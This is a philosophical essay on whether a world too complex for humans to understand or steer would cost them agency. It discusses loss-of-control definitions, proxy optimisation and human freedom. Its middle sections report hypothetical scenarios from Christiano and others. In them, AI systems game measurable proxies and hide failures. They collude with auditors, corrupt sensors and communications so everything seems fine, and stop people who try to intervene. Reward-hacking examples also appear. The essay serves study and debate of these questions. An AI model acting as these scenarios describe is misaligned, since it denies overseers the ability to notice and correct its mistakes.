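# Would a world too complex for humans to understand or steer be a loss of human agency?

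## What the question asks

AI systems are doing a growing share of the work of companies, governments and laboratories. If they keep improving, they could produce an economy, science and politics that no human can understand. Philosophers, computer scientists and AI policy researchers disagree about whether people in such a world would have lost their agency, roughly their ability to shape events through their own choices. They also disagree about whether the loss would matter if everyone lived well.

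A prosperous city some decades from now might use AI systems to balance its power grid, set its banks' lending terms, and plan its housing and transport. Wages rise, rents stay modest, and the power supply is reliable. The city still has an elected council and an office that takes complaints. Then the planning system closes the tram line to the harbour. Residents object, the council asks for reasons, and the system returns several thousand pages that nobody on the council or at the university can check. The closure may have prevented a housing shortage ten years later, or it may have been a mistake. Nobody can say why the line closed or what would have happened if it had stayed open, and the same is true of most of what happens on the grid and in the banks. No one has seized power and no machine has disobeyed an order, but the residents, who still vote every four years, cannot tell what their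 votes change.

### Understanding, steering, agency and control

Whether these residents have lost anything depends on which ability one means, and in ordinary speech people treat several as one. *Understanding* means being able to explain why something happens and predict what would happen if one acted differently. *Steering* means choosing where society should go, telling whether it is going there, and changing its course if it is not. *Agency* is the capacity to form one's own aims and bring them about by one's own choices. A group can have it as well as a person. An *incomprehensible world* is one whose main economic, political and technical processes no person or human institution can understand. A world that baffles the average voter does not count as incomprehensible if some ministry or university department could work out what is going on.

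The city does reach that point. Its residents can choose a direction by voting for a greener city or a cheaper one. They have a harder time telling whether the city is heading that way when nobody can trace what any decision did, and they cannot find out whether a vote changes its course at all.

In daily life, too, people can understand something without being able to steer it, and the reverse. A cook who knows why a sauce has split, and rescues it, has both abilities. A weather forecaster can explain a storm but can't change it. Most drivers can steer a car without being able to explain how its engine works. A small child whose parents are moving the family abroad can neither explain the move nor stop it, and may be perfectly happy.

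The driver is the contested case. She cannot explain combustion, but she knows what happens if she turns the wheel or lifts her foot, and by the definition above that is some understanding. People who think steering requires understanding will say she understands the part that matters, while those who disagree will say that knowing so little hardly counts as understanding. The city falls somewhere between the driver and the child, because its residents can vote and complain but do not know whether doing so changes anything.

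Control needs a more careful definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) found that even writers who discuss the loss of control at length tend not to define control. The paper defines it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This rules out travelling faster than light, which is unattainable, and winning the lottery, which nobody can do reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because it comes whatever anyone does. Likewise, if the city would have prospered whatever its residents wanted, their prosperity doesn't show that they control anything.

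Chin and colleagues also rank goals by level, borrowing from management theory. Operational goals are procedural and easy to check, such as keeping tonight's voltage steady. Tactical goals are broader and support a longer plan, such as building a new substation in the harbour district before winter. Strategic goals are long-term and rather ill-defined at first, such as running the whole city on clean power within a generation. The paper places ideals above these. Ideals are the missions, visions and final ends that answer the question "why?", such as a city where people without much money can live decently.

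People can lose control at one level and keep it at another. Residents who don't know how the grid balances its load, but who chose clean power and got it, have given up operational control and kept strategic control. Nearly everyone who uses electricity today is in roughly that position. A resident seems worse off in the opposite position, where she manages her household, job and savings exactly as she likes but has no influence on what the city is turning into.

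The rungs depend on one another, though. Chin and colleagues say control requires the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough different responses to meet whatever comes up ("requisite variety"). It also requires that the lower goals serve the higher ones. If nobody can check whether closing a tram line helps or hurts people with little money, the residents have less control over their ideal than they appear to.

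It also matters whose control is at issue. Chin and colleagues distinguish individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity as a whole, and agency can be divided the same way. The Apollo programme, one of their examples, needed up to 400,000 workers at its height. The United States put a man on the moon, though no single worker did. The reverse happens in a traffic jam, where each motorist chooses her own route but together they produce a jam that nobody chose. The residents of the city may well be like the motorists. They could choose their careers, spouses and hobbies more freely than their grandparents could, while the city as a whole chose very little.

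Evidence about one kind of agency is therefore weak evidence about the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, treats autonomy mainly as a person's ability to set goals in line with their own values and act on them. It raises the possibility that many small losses of autonomy could add up across economic and political systems and affect society at large. But it calls this highly speculative and notes that researchers lack methods for detecting such a combined effect.

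### Losing control of an AI system

"Loss of control" usually refers to something narrower than a world too complex for humans to understand or steer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition because it limits emergency planning to the most serious cases, though a footnote includes the "complete marginalization of humanity" among the possible results.

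The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges the danger by whether AI systems can undermine control, whether they are inclined to do so, and whether people deploy them where they could do much harm. Even if the city's systems never hid anything, never resisted a shutdown and always did as their operators asked, the residents would still be unable to say why the tram line closed. Conversely, an AI system might escape its operators' control in a world that people otherwise understand quite well, and engineers might reconstruct afterwards exactly how it happened.

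The two can overlap. If the city could not keep its hospitals running without the systems, switching them off would be extremely harmful, and that would meet half of the definition. The other half, that the systems are outside anyone's control, is in dispute.

Other official descriptions are closer to the city example. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described a "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems and the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. In another version, people stop checking the decisions because they trust the systems and nobody requires them to check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats passively ceding control as a loss of control, alongside AI systems actively undermining it. Most attention has gone to the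 active kind. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collected more than thirty definitions of the AI control problem and related problems, and nearly all concern how to make a machine do the right thing or have the right goals.

Chin and colleagues think this emphasis leaves out control over the things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. People can lose that control without any machine gaining it. In one of their examples, a court is so overwhelmed by fake evidence made with AI that the judges can no longer do what they set out to do, even though no AI system has taken charge of the court. They add that losses like this don't require anything near superintelligence and have been possible for a long time. That follows fairly from so broad a definition, but it means that "loss of control" in their sense includes many ordinary failures. Someone who wants to show that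 the city is a special danger therefore has to show more than that it fits the definition.

### Where the idea comes from

The worry is much older than these reports. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) began with checkers programs that, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the person who had written them. Wiener conceded that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they can build, but argued that they might understand it too late. For example, the owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

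Wiener compared people in this position to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but cannot stand up because they cannot feel where their limbs are. An off switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

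The difficulty Wiener described was mainly one of speed. Machine and operator work on different time scales, so the operator understands what has happened only after the event. The city poses a harder problem if no amount of time would be enough to understand it. Wiener also noticed a version of the problem that involves no machine. An individual scientist works within a process so long that he can survey only a small part of it, and can only partly judge whether it serves the ends he cares about.

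Forty years later, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought a passage describing something very like the city to a wide audience. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the bombings murderous and criminally insane, but wrote that he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

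Kaczynski supposed that people would let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions brought better results. He did not suppose that people would hand power to machines on purpose or that machines would seize it. Society would meanwhile grow so complex that no human could intelligently make the decisions that kept it running. By then people would depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". The other possibility he considered was that a small elite would keep control of the large systems. If its members were kind, everyone else might have their needs met and be happy, but still not be free.

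The passage adds to Wiener the idea that people could drift into losing control through steps that are each sensible at the time, without ever deciding to give it up. But the argument has a gap, because Kaczynski assumed that if people could not make the decisions themselves, the machines would be in effective control. A board of directors cannot do its engineers' work either, but it can still tell them what to build and dismiss them if they build something else. Much of the later debate is about whether people could have that kind of control over AI systems.

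### Three questions and five views

The question combines three separate questions, which are whether an incomprehensible world would arise, whether it would reduce human agency, and whether that would be bad. People who disagree about the city are often answering different ones.

Whether such a world would arise is a forecasting question. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) base the fear of losing the future to AI systems on the assumptions that automating most of the economy will become both possible and desirable, and that people will not understand the systems well enough to be sure they are fully aligned with what their operators want. They thought both assumptions plausible, and that a gradual shift, which people might hardly notice until they depended on AI almost entirely, was perhaps more likely than a sudden one. These assumptions are not enough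 to make the world incomprehensible, because people could be unsure what a system will do next and still understand fairly well how the economy works.

Whether such a world would reduce agency depends on whose agency and which rung of the ladder one means, and on whether people can steer what they do not understand. Whether the reduction would be bad is an ethical question. Whittlestone and Clarke asked what people should choose if handing decisions to AI systems could solve problems no one has yet solved, but would reduce human autonomy and understanding. They expected reasonable disagreement, partly because cultures may value autonomy very differently.

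One can answer yes to any of the three questions and no to the next. Five views have grown up around them.

- People would lose the power to notice and correct mistakes, so that a world which looked fine could go badly wrong without anyone being able to put it right; this is the fear behind the scenarios of the AI researcher Paul Christiano.
- It would be a loss even if life went well, because directing one's own life and society has a worth that good results cannot replace.
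- Nobody ever understood or steered the world in the first place, so an incomprehensible future would take away much less than it seems to.
- People can steer through AI systems they do not understand, provided they can set the aims and judge what comes of them.
- Giving up control can be acceptable, at least under some conditions, even if it really is a reduction in human agency.

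## The view that people would lose the power to notice and correct mistakes

On the first of the five views, the danger of an incomprehensible world is that nobody could notice a mistake. If the city cannot tell whether closing the tram line was right, it cannot know that it should reopen the line. The best-known argument for taking this danger seriously is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a post on the online forum LessWrong. The post describes what he thought would probably go wrong if researchers failed at "intent alignment", which means building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. He thought it more likely than not that researchers would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe.

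### How measurable goals could win out

Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a good model of his behaviour and search it for whatever would win his vote. Both methods suit any goal that people can measure easily and soon. They don't suit helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well.

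Christiano gives several more pairs like this. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and raising people's reported satisfaction is easier to measure than helping them live good lives. The more easily measured goal in each pair is a *proxy*, a stand-in for what people want. Organisations already find proxies easier to pursue than the goals they stand in for. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap, because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores best.

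People would therefore give AI systems more and more work and set them proxies as targets, and for a while this would go well. A company that raises its profits often does so by making things people want, and police who reduce complaints may be making the streets safer. As the systems get better at improving these measures, though, they would find ways to do it that don't serve the original goals. Christiano expects companies to end up mostly manipulating consumers, capturing their regulators, and committing extortion and theft. The police would hide their failures and suppress complaints. When investors wanted to do some good with their profits, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had.

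In the city, a planning system might work to raise residents' average satisfaction with transport, as measured by a yearly survey. In its first years it gets the buses to run on time. Later, closing the harbour's tram line raises the average faster, because the people who live there complain most and many of them leave the city once the line is gone. Nobody told the system to drive them out, and nothing in the survey shows that it did.

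People can respond by improving the proxy, for instance by surveying those who leave, and by forbidding particular abuses. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a time. But as the systems and their interactions grow more complex, the repairs become too hard for humans to work out. People then hand that work over to systems also chosen by trial and error against some measurable target. Anyone attempting a large reform would be working against millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

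People might never all agree that things had gone wrong. Many would have a vague sense of it, and some would press for reform without knowing what to aim at. Well-informed people would be unsure, because most people really would be getting richer, and looking prosperous is easy to measure. A country that slowed down would soon fall behind the others in wealth and military strength. At present, people strongly influence where society goes by talking and thinking about the future they want. Christiano fears that this influence would weaken, relative to reasoning sharpened by trial and error, until people "lose any real ability to influence our society's trajectory".

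People in this scenario can still choose a direction for society, but they cannot steer it, because they can no longer tell whether it is heading that way. This scenario, the first part of the post, does not require AI systems that seek influence for themselves. The second part describes such systems, which eventually turn on the people who depend on them, and is closer to what most writers mean by loss of control.

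### Judging by results alone

In 2021 Christiano told a longer story, in which society handles AI more competently than he expects and the outcome is still worse than he expects. AI systems first run factories, warehouses and shipping, and advise investors and defence departments. The people involved understand all this at first, but later they can no longer follow the designs. Nobody knows quite what the robots in a factory are doing or why one robot is better than another. The case for an investment depends on strange forecasts of where the whole economy will be in six months. Military planners cannot picture a war in which each side tries to shoot down billions of drones.

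So people judge by results. Companies pay their shareholders, products sell, bank balances go up, and cities stay safe in elaborate war games. But there are some embarrassing failures. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report a great quarter without the revenue to match. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city after finding that they could corrupt communications to make everything there seem fine.

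People deal with each of these sensibly. When a fraud comes to light, they penalise it heavily when training the next adviser. They use the corrected accounts, check on the city by satellite, audit the auditors and put up a hundred more cameras. These repairs all work because somebody eventually found out what had happened. The systems learn to avoid anything that people would later recognise as a problem, which is what people want as long as they would recognise the real problems.

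Later in the story, people can no longer tell whether something is wrong. When they investigate a worrying claim, some of the AI auditors tell them there is no problem. Other auditors, trained to be more sceptical, always find a problem but can never demonstrate it in a way a person would understand. An inspector who takes a factory apart finds rooms full of machinery she cannot identify, and has to ask another AI system whether the factory is making household goods or weapons. Meanwhile, people are healthier, happier and better educated by every measure they have. The story ends when the systems for detecting problems break down and no report shows it. Machines take over or destroy the sensors, good news keeps arriving, and anyone who tries to intervene is stopped or killed.

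Christiano's story ends violently, but on this view people had already lost what matters when they could no longer tell a real warning from a bogus one. Wiener's bottle-maker at least learned of his mistake when he went bankrupt, whereas the systems in Christiano's story have become very good at preventing the events people would learn from.

A reader of the story asked why some security system wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano agreed that it would if people could follow the explanation. The story therefore depends on a plan that doesn't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch, perhaps because the plan involves interactions among thousands of computer systems. He considered this assumption one of the main ways the story was gloomier than his real expectations. He also thought it quite possible that people with AI help would solve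 the alignment problem in the years such a change would take.

Christiano had made a similar point in the comments under the 2019 post. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, objected that readers would miss that such scenarios end with AI systems controlling all the military force that matters. Christiano replied that if specifying goals were the only difficulty, people could probably build systems that avoid killing anyone. They might train a system to do whatever it predicts will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. The videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. To see the problem, people would have to understand "complicated facts about the situation that are beyond human comprehension".

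Shulman reminded Christiano that he had described how a system could tamper with the camera. Christiano thought such tampering would come late, because most ways of corrupting a sensor leave hints along the way that even a weaker AI could pick up. The two also disagreed about whether a world could stay half out of control for long. Christiano conceded that the first part of his account was misleading on this point, since the period it described might be quite short.

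### A model of a proxy that leaves something out

Stories can make a weak argument feel strong, so it helps that *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) states part of the argument for this view mathematically. This makes it easier to see what the conclusion depends on.

In their model, a person cares about *L* features of the world and is always better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a lowest possible level. The person can change the world only through a machine, and she gives it an objective that mentions only *J* of the *L* features. The machine then changes the world step by step, within the resource limits, and eventually raises its objective as high as it can go.

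If the world settles into a final state, every feature that the objective leaves out will be at its lowest possible value. If any of a neglected feature were left, the machine could give up a little of it, use the freed resources on a feature that counts, and raise its score, so the state would not be final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this result alone doesn't mean the person is worse off, since what she gained might outweigh what she lost.

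Their main theorem gives the conditions under which she must end up worse off, and by how much. It requires that, for every level of well-being, the set of feasible states of the world at least that good for her is "compact", which here means roughly that no feature can grow or shrink without limit while she stays at least that well off. Then, for any chosen level, however low, a machine that maximises any incomplete objective will eventually take her below it, provided that the floor of a neglected feature is low enough. This condition is also necessary, because where it fails a machine can push some incomplete objective to the limit without holding her below every such level.

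They apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the objective because those are easier to measure. As the system optimises, total value rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. The eventual result is a loss whichever two of the four the designers choose.

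In a smaller example, invented to illustrate the arithmetic, the city has 12 units of resources to divide among transport, housing and flood defences. The true value of a division is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so the first unit spent on anything adds more value than the tenth. The planning system's proxy leaves out flood defences and adds up only the square roots for transport and housing.

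| Transport, housing, flood defences | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

If the city begins by overspending on flood defences, the system at first raises both the proxy and the true value. The true value peaks when spending is divided equally. After that, the proxy keeps rising as the system takes more from flood defences, but the true value falls. The first two units taken after that point lower the true value by only 0.11, which hardly anyone would notice, and the last two lower it by 0.99.

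Anyone who can see the last row of the table can repair the damage by adding flood defences to the proxy, and the same system will then return the city to 4, 4, 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find something similar in their model. A person who changes the objective at regular intervals benefits from the machine, at least in theory, even under pessimistic assumptions about its behaviour. But she bases each change on the current state of resources, so she has to know what that state is.

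Suppose the council learns about flood defences only from a report, which gives them as 4 units when they are really 0. The council will calculate the city's true value as 6.90, higher than it has ever been, and leave the proxy unchanged. Anyone who knows that the city has only 12 units in total can still tell that something is wrong, because the reported figures add up to 16. A clerk could do that sum in a small city with three goods, but people in a world too complex to understand would have lost checks of that sort.

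The model supports a weaker conclusion than the stories suggest. In the model, the machine cuts the goods its objective leaves out because any cut frees resources for the goods it includes. Outside the model, the measured goods often depend on the neglected ones. A flood would wreck the housing, so a system that planned decades ahead for housing would fund some flood defences even if its objective left them out. The loss in the example is also modest, about 18 per cent compared with the best division of resources, because flood defences cannot fall below zero. An unlimited loss requires a neglected good that can get extremely bad. The mathematics is also not specific to AI. It would apply equally well to a ministry that pursued a badly chosen target without limit, though ministries seldom do this.

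### Would people notice in time?

People often notice when a measure has gone wrong. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for solving a large class of planning problems, and he later used it to plan his diet. He told his wife to feed him whatever diet the computer produced. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he returned to a sensible diet.

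One critic of Christiano's argument concluded from this that when people get a powerful new method, they try it on everything, soon find out where it doesn't work, and stop using it there, usually without much harm. For example, people did not forget about love or justice just because no one could program them into computers.

Dantzig, though, needed no theory of nutrition to see that 500 gallons of vinegar was not a meal, and he was free to ignore the answer. The systems in Christiano's scenario act on their own, run most of the economy, and make mistakes that are harder to recognise. The history of earlier technology is therefore reassuring about obvious errors, but it is little evidence that people would catch the errors these systems make.

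In a comment under Christiano's post, Donald Hobson argued in more detail that people would notice mistakes. A system meant to reduce crime figures might lengthen the form for reporting a crime. Fewer people would report crimes, but the police would soon see why and put a stop to it. The system would have to go through many such corrections before it found a method that nobody noticed, and after a few public failures people would be slower to trust it. That seems right for the early years, but it is less reassuring about later ones, because correcting a system whenever people catch it steadily pushes it towards methods they don't catch.

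The critic who told the Dantzig story also complained, at the end of the 2010s, of seeing no sign that any of this was happening. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) offered some examples, the most useful of which involves no AI. American police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and commanders' promotions and pay came to depend on its figures. Clarke, relying on a podcast, says the system made cities much safer at first, then led officers to record crimes as less serious than they were, or not at all. In New York, reported crime fell by 80 per cent, but officers in interviews put the real fall at about 40 per cent.

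If those figures are right, they fit the argument closely, including the early success. They also show that people found out, which Clarke thinks was possible because human institutions are fairly open to inspection, whereas machine learning systems are hard to interpret. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that researchers can examine a neural network far more easily than a police officer's brain, so replacing officers one at a time should not make tampering much harder to catch. He thought replacing the whole department with a single system probably would, but he expected that to happen only after it was too late for people to intervene.

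Clarke accepted much of this, but doubted that AI systems would keep filling jobs designed for people if some other arrangement worked better. Another commenter compared a newspaper editor, who can explain why she put a story on the front page, with the algorithm that picks posts for a Facebook user. Neither side had much evidence about how automated institutions would be organised, though much of their disagreement depends on it.

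Evidence of "reward hacking", in which an AI system raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the objective its designers wrote, bears on whether a proxy can diverge from its purpose, but not on whether people would fail to notice. In one example from the discussion of Christiano's post, a program playing a boat-racing video game went after power-ups instead of completing the race. This shows that even a simple system can satisfy a proxy while defeating its purpose, without any plan to deceive anyone. But a person watching the video can see that the boat isn't racing. Every reported case has the same limitation, because someone had to find the hack to report it. Subtler hacks by more capable systems would make it more credible that proxies fail under optimization pressure, but someone would have noticed those hacks too. To test whether people would fail to notice, researchers would have to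 hide a known fault in work too complex to check directly, and see whether people with realistic help could find it.

### Would capable systems favour measurable goals?

Another objection is that the argument treats a limitation of today's AI as permanent. Tobias Baumann commented under the post that people and organisations also chase what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI isn't inherently limited to measurable goals. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with machine learning, which he summed up as trying a lot of things and doing more of what works. He added that getting past this approach would, in a real sense, require solving alignment.

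Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, went further. He argued that a system that understands the world doesn't need trial and error to decide what to do, and that no one could train it that way on most of the tasks that worry Christiano, because the results take years to come in. For example, a system would struggle to learn from experience whether a certain kind of extortion leads to an arrest some months later. Developers would more likely train systems to follow instructions on many short tasks, and rely on them to do the same on longer ones. People can grasp a subtle aim in an unfamiliar job from a few words of explanation, without drifting towards whatever part of the job is easiest to count, and a system that had learned to follow instructions might also avoid that drift.

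Christiano answered that people are the ones using trial and error. The system may fully understand what it is doing, but the people choosing it do not, so they choose it by its results. Two systems might score equally well in training, though one has learned to do what people mean and the other to do whatever they would rate highly. The two behave alike as long as people can judge their work, so testing that work cannot show which is which. They start to behave differently when people can no longer judge it.

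Ngo then distinguished the ratings used in training from the checks people make once a system is in use. The ratings have to be quick because developers need so many of them. The later checks can be far more thorough, and whole academic disciplines might spend years studying the effects of the most powerful systems. A system that had learned to please the quick raters would have had no practice at fooling the thorough ones, so people would probably catch it. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the two kinds of checking, because developers would do their best to build systems that also passed the thorough checks and would learn from the ones that failed. If training could take a system from tasks lasting a second to tasks lasting a month, he didn't think extending that to two years would be a very large step.

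They disagreed less than the length of their exchange suggests. Both thought the outcome depended on how systems apply what they learn in training to situations unlike it, and neither claimed to know how that would go. Christiano estimated a chance of between 25% and 75% that developers who really tried would get systems with something like the intended goals. That estimate is too uncertain to support a prediction that measurable goals will take over, or to justify relying on capable systems to pursue what people mean.

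Ngo also questioned whether AI would on balance weaken people's ability to steer at all, and whether competitive pressure would drive the scenario. He found it hard to see politics as a ruthless contest over measurable results, because voters hardly read the laws their representatives pass and governments ignore most of what economists tell them about raising national income. He added that the effects of millions of systems pursuing different simple goals might largely cancel out. Christiano replied that, even without fiercer competition, firms and agencies that pursue measurable goals will grow at the expense of the rest if those goals become easier to achieve. This seems plausible for companies, but less so for courts, schools and planning offices, which rarely go out of business.

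### If people noticed, could they act?

Even people who knew something was wrong might fail to correct it. Clarke thought the original post left unclear why they would fail, and suggested five reasons. A firm or ministry that gave up its AI systems alone would fall behind those that kept them. People who benefited from the systems would lobby against restrictions. Those who said all was well could cite figures, while doubters would have little more than a feeling that life could be better. Society might come to depend on the systems as it now depends on electricity, and it would have too few people to take over because most of its medical and law schools would have closed. Finally, the systems might resist losing influence, because that would lower the scores they were working to raise.

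Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe had good reason to trade land for guns, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars of the early nineteenth century. Trade with the British also made the Māori richer at first. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 per cent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. When the two peoples' aims later diverged, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. Clarke regards this as far from decisive evidence. The case is a better parallel for failing to correct a mistake than for failing to notice one, because the Māori who fought the British knew what they were losing.

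Of the five reasons, the lack of clear evidence is the most closely tied to the world being incomprehensible. Lobbying, rivalry and dependence can delay fixing even a mistake that everyone understands, as they have with climate change. But people who want to overcome these obstacles usually begin by showing others what is going wrong, and in Christiano's later story nobody can do that.

### Why incomprehensibility would be bad on this view

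On this view, an incomprehensible world is bad because people can't see its mistakes. If the planning system reliably pursued what residents want, including things they had never thought to list, the thousands of pages about the tram line would matter to them about as little as the calculations behind a bridge matter to drivers. Christiano's scenario is explicitly about what happens if intent alignment fails. Clarke suspected that something like it could happen even if alignment succeeded, but did not pursue the idea.

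The residents would still need a way to know that the system was reliable, and they could not find out by examining its decisions once they could no longer judge them. They would need to have tested the system while they could still judge its work, or to understand how it came to have its goals. Drivers who trust a bridge rely on engineers who can check the calculations. So even on this view people need some understanding, though it might be enough to understand the system without understanding the city it runs.

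How much people would lose is also unclear. Clarke listed possibilities ranging from slow extinction to a world much better than the present one, in which people had corrected the proxies until these captured most of what matters. Christiano seems to have had in mind something in between, where people live better than they do now but have only a small say in the long-term future. In another of Clarke's possibilities, AI systems have cured disease and ageing, and people spend their lives in addictive but unrewarding virtual realities, with no real freedom and no understanding of the world. Someone who cares only about catching mistakes can object that such lives are a mistake. That objection would no longer apply if the lives were rewarding and the systems could be trusted to keep them so, even though people would be no freer and would understand no more.

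## The view that it would be a loss even if life went well

Suppose the city's systems reliably pursue what the residents want, and closing the tram line was the right decision. Someone who fears only uncorrected mistakes would have no objection. People who hold the second view think the residents have still lost something, though they disagree about what.

According to Chin and colleagues' summary, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways AI systems could disempower people. They could actively exercise power over people (domination), weaken people's power to get desirable things (incapacitation), or play the key role in determining humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Bales was writing about AI takeover, but his distinctions also help describe losses in a city where nothing has taken over. People could suffer any of these losses and still live well, because they may be given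 what they can no longer get for themselves.

### Choices that make no difference

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes helping someone as steering her future in roughly the direction she would steer it herself. A human helper leaves her plenty to do, because no human can foresee and arrange another person's life in detail. A far more intelligent helper might do so much that her choices no longer affected how things turned out, or she might come to trust it so completely that she stopped trying.

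In Yudkowsky's example of the broken connection, an AI forecasts that a woman will earn $999,750 if left to herself. Its goal is for her to have at least a million, so it gives her $250 and leaves. On one way of counting, she made 99.975 per cent of the money herself. But if she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have forecast that too and given her the whole million, so she would have ended up with a million either way.

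Another AI gives her a million dollars whatever she does. She earns the same $999,750 and finishes with $1,999,750. This AI has given her four thousand times as much as the first, but on the view Yudkowsky defends it has interfered less, because every dollar she earns still makes her a dollar richer.

The argument behind the example is about authorship:

1. A life is someone's own work only to the extent that how it goes depends on her choices.
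2. It matters that a life is one's own work, apart from whether it goes well.
3. A capable enough helper could make her life go equally well whatever she chose.
4. So its help could cost her something that matters even while her life went well.

Yudkowsky found it odd that the woman should care how the AI arrived at the sum, since she receives the same $250 whether it calculated her exact shortfall or simply had $250 to give away. A commenter under the essay suggested that the important difference is what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. That seems right, and it helps explain the complaint. A student whose parents would have bought her a university place if she had failed her exams may reasonably feel that her results counted for less, even if her parents never had to pay.

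The example also shows how limited the loss might be. If the woman were on course to earn three million, the AI would give her nothing and her work would matter as usual. A guaranteed minimum makes effort pointless only below the minimum. She would lose authorship altogether only if a helper arranged everything she cared about, including her friendships and skills.

The second premise separates this view from the first. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't care whether he or an AI cured cancer, so long as somebody did, but that he does care whether he steers his own life. It wouldn't help if the AI hid what it was doing, since he wants to steer his life and not merely believe that he does. Others are less sure that control is valuable in this way. Chin and colleagues cite Sven Nyholm's argument that being in control is not always good. Experiments can test whether people want control that gains them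 nothing.

Yudkowsky applied the same thought to a whole civilisation in *Amputation of Destiny*. He discusses the Culture, from Iain M. Banks's novels, where superintelligent machines called Minds run the major ships and population centres. Its people live in perfect health for about four hundred years and ask a Mind when they want something. Yudkowsky thinks the Culture has the same fault as Narnia, where four children supposedly help to save a country, but the lion Aslan does the work and they are "just along for the ride".

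Yudkowsky asks his readers whether they would prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around. An imaginary opponent replies that the question is silly, because nobody could remove the Minds and keep the wealth. Yudkowsky answers that the Minds are then a price to be paid. This seems to me the clearest way to understand the second view, because accepting the Minds could be well worth it and still be a loss.

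One commenter thought Yudkowsky had missed the Minds' purpose, which is to keep people who want glory or power for themselves from wrecking a society that benefits everyone. Human societies have always produced such people. If the commenter is right, removing the Minds might not give ordinary people a larger part in history, because conquerors might take the Minds' place.

In Bales's terms, the woman with the million dollars is comfortably incapacitated, while the people of the Culture are disenfranchised. Neither case depends on complexity itself. To be the author of her life, a resident of the city has to know roughly what will happen if she opens a café or retrains as a nurse, but she doesn't need to know how the power grid balances its load.

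The least harmful way to help people that Yudkowsky could think of was to give them a world with better rules, stable and understandable enough to use for their own purposes. He had come to admire the legal practice of following precedent because it lets people foresee the legal consequences of what they do and plan around them. Similarly, people know that gravity won't adapt to their needs, so instead of praying to it they learn its rules and build aeroplanes. He added that modern legal systems already aren't understandable enough, since no one can know all the regulations.

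Another commenter doubted that such rules could stay simple. Rules that reflected what people want might be so complicated that only an intelligence could apply them, and people would again be living under a mind they could not predict. The more closely the planning system fits each decision to a resident's circumstances, the harder it is for her to predict its decisions from any rule she could learn.

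### A kindly master

A person can also be unfree without anyone ever interfering with her. The usual example is a slave with a kind master, who lets her do as she likes but could change his mind tomorrow. Political philosophers in the republican tradition, of whom Philip Pettit is the best known today, call her condition domination. They mean that she is subject to a power that could interfere with her at will, whether or not it does. Applied to the city, their argument would go like this:

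1. Anyone subject to such a power is unfree, even if it never interferes.
2. Residents who depended on AI systems they could neither hold to account nor replace would be subject to such a power.
3. So they would be unfree, however well the systems treated them.

The philosopher Seth Lazar similarly argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, just because he is a dictator. Lazar defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. Rules that limit the powerful restore some equality, because the people who have to obey a decision can also hold the decision-maker to standards they set together.

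The second premise is the weak point. By assumption, the city's systems reliably pursue what residents want. If they couldn't do anything else, it isn't obvious that they have a will of their own, or that they could interfere at will. A republican can answer that the residents still depend entirely on the systems' character, and that a slave whose master is incapable of cruelty still cannot leave. I find that answer fairly convincing if the residents can't replace the systems, and much less so if they can.

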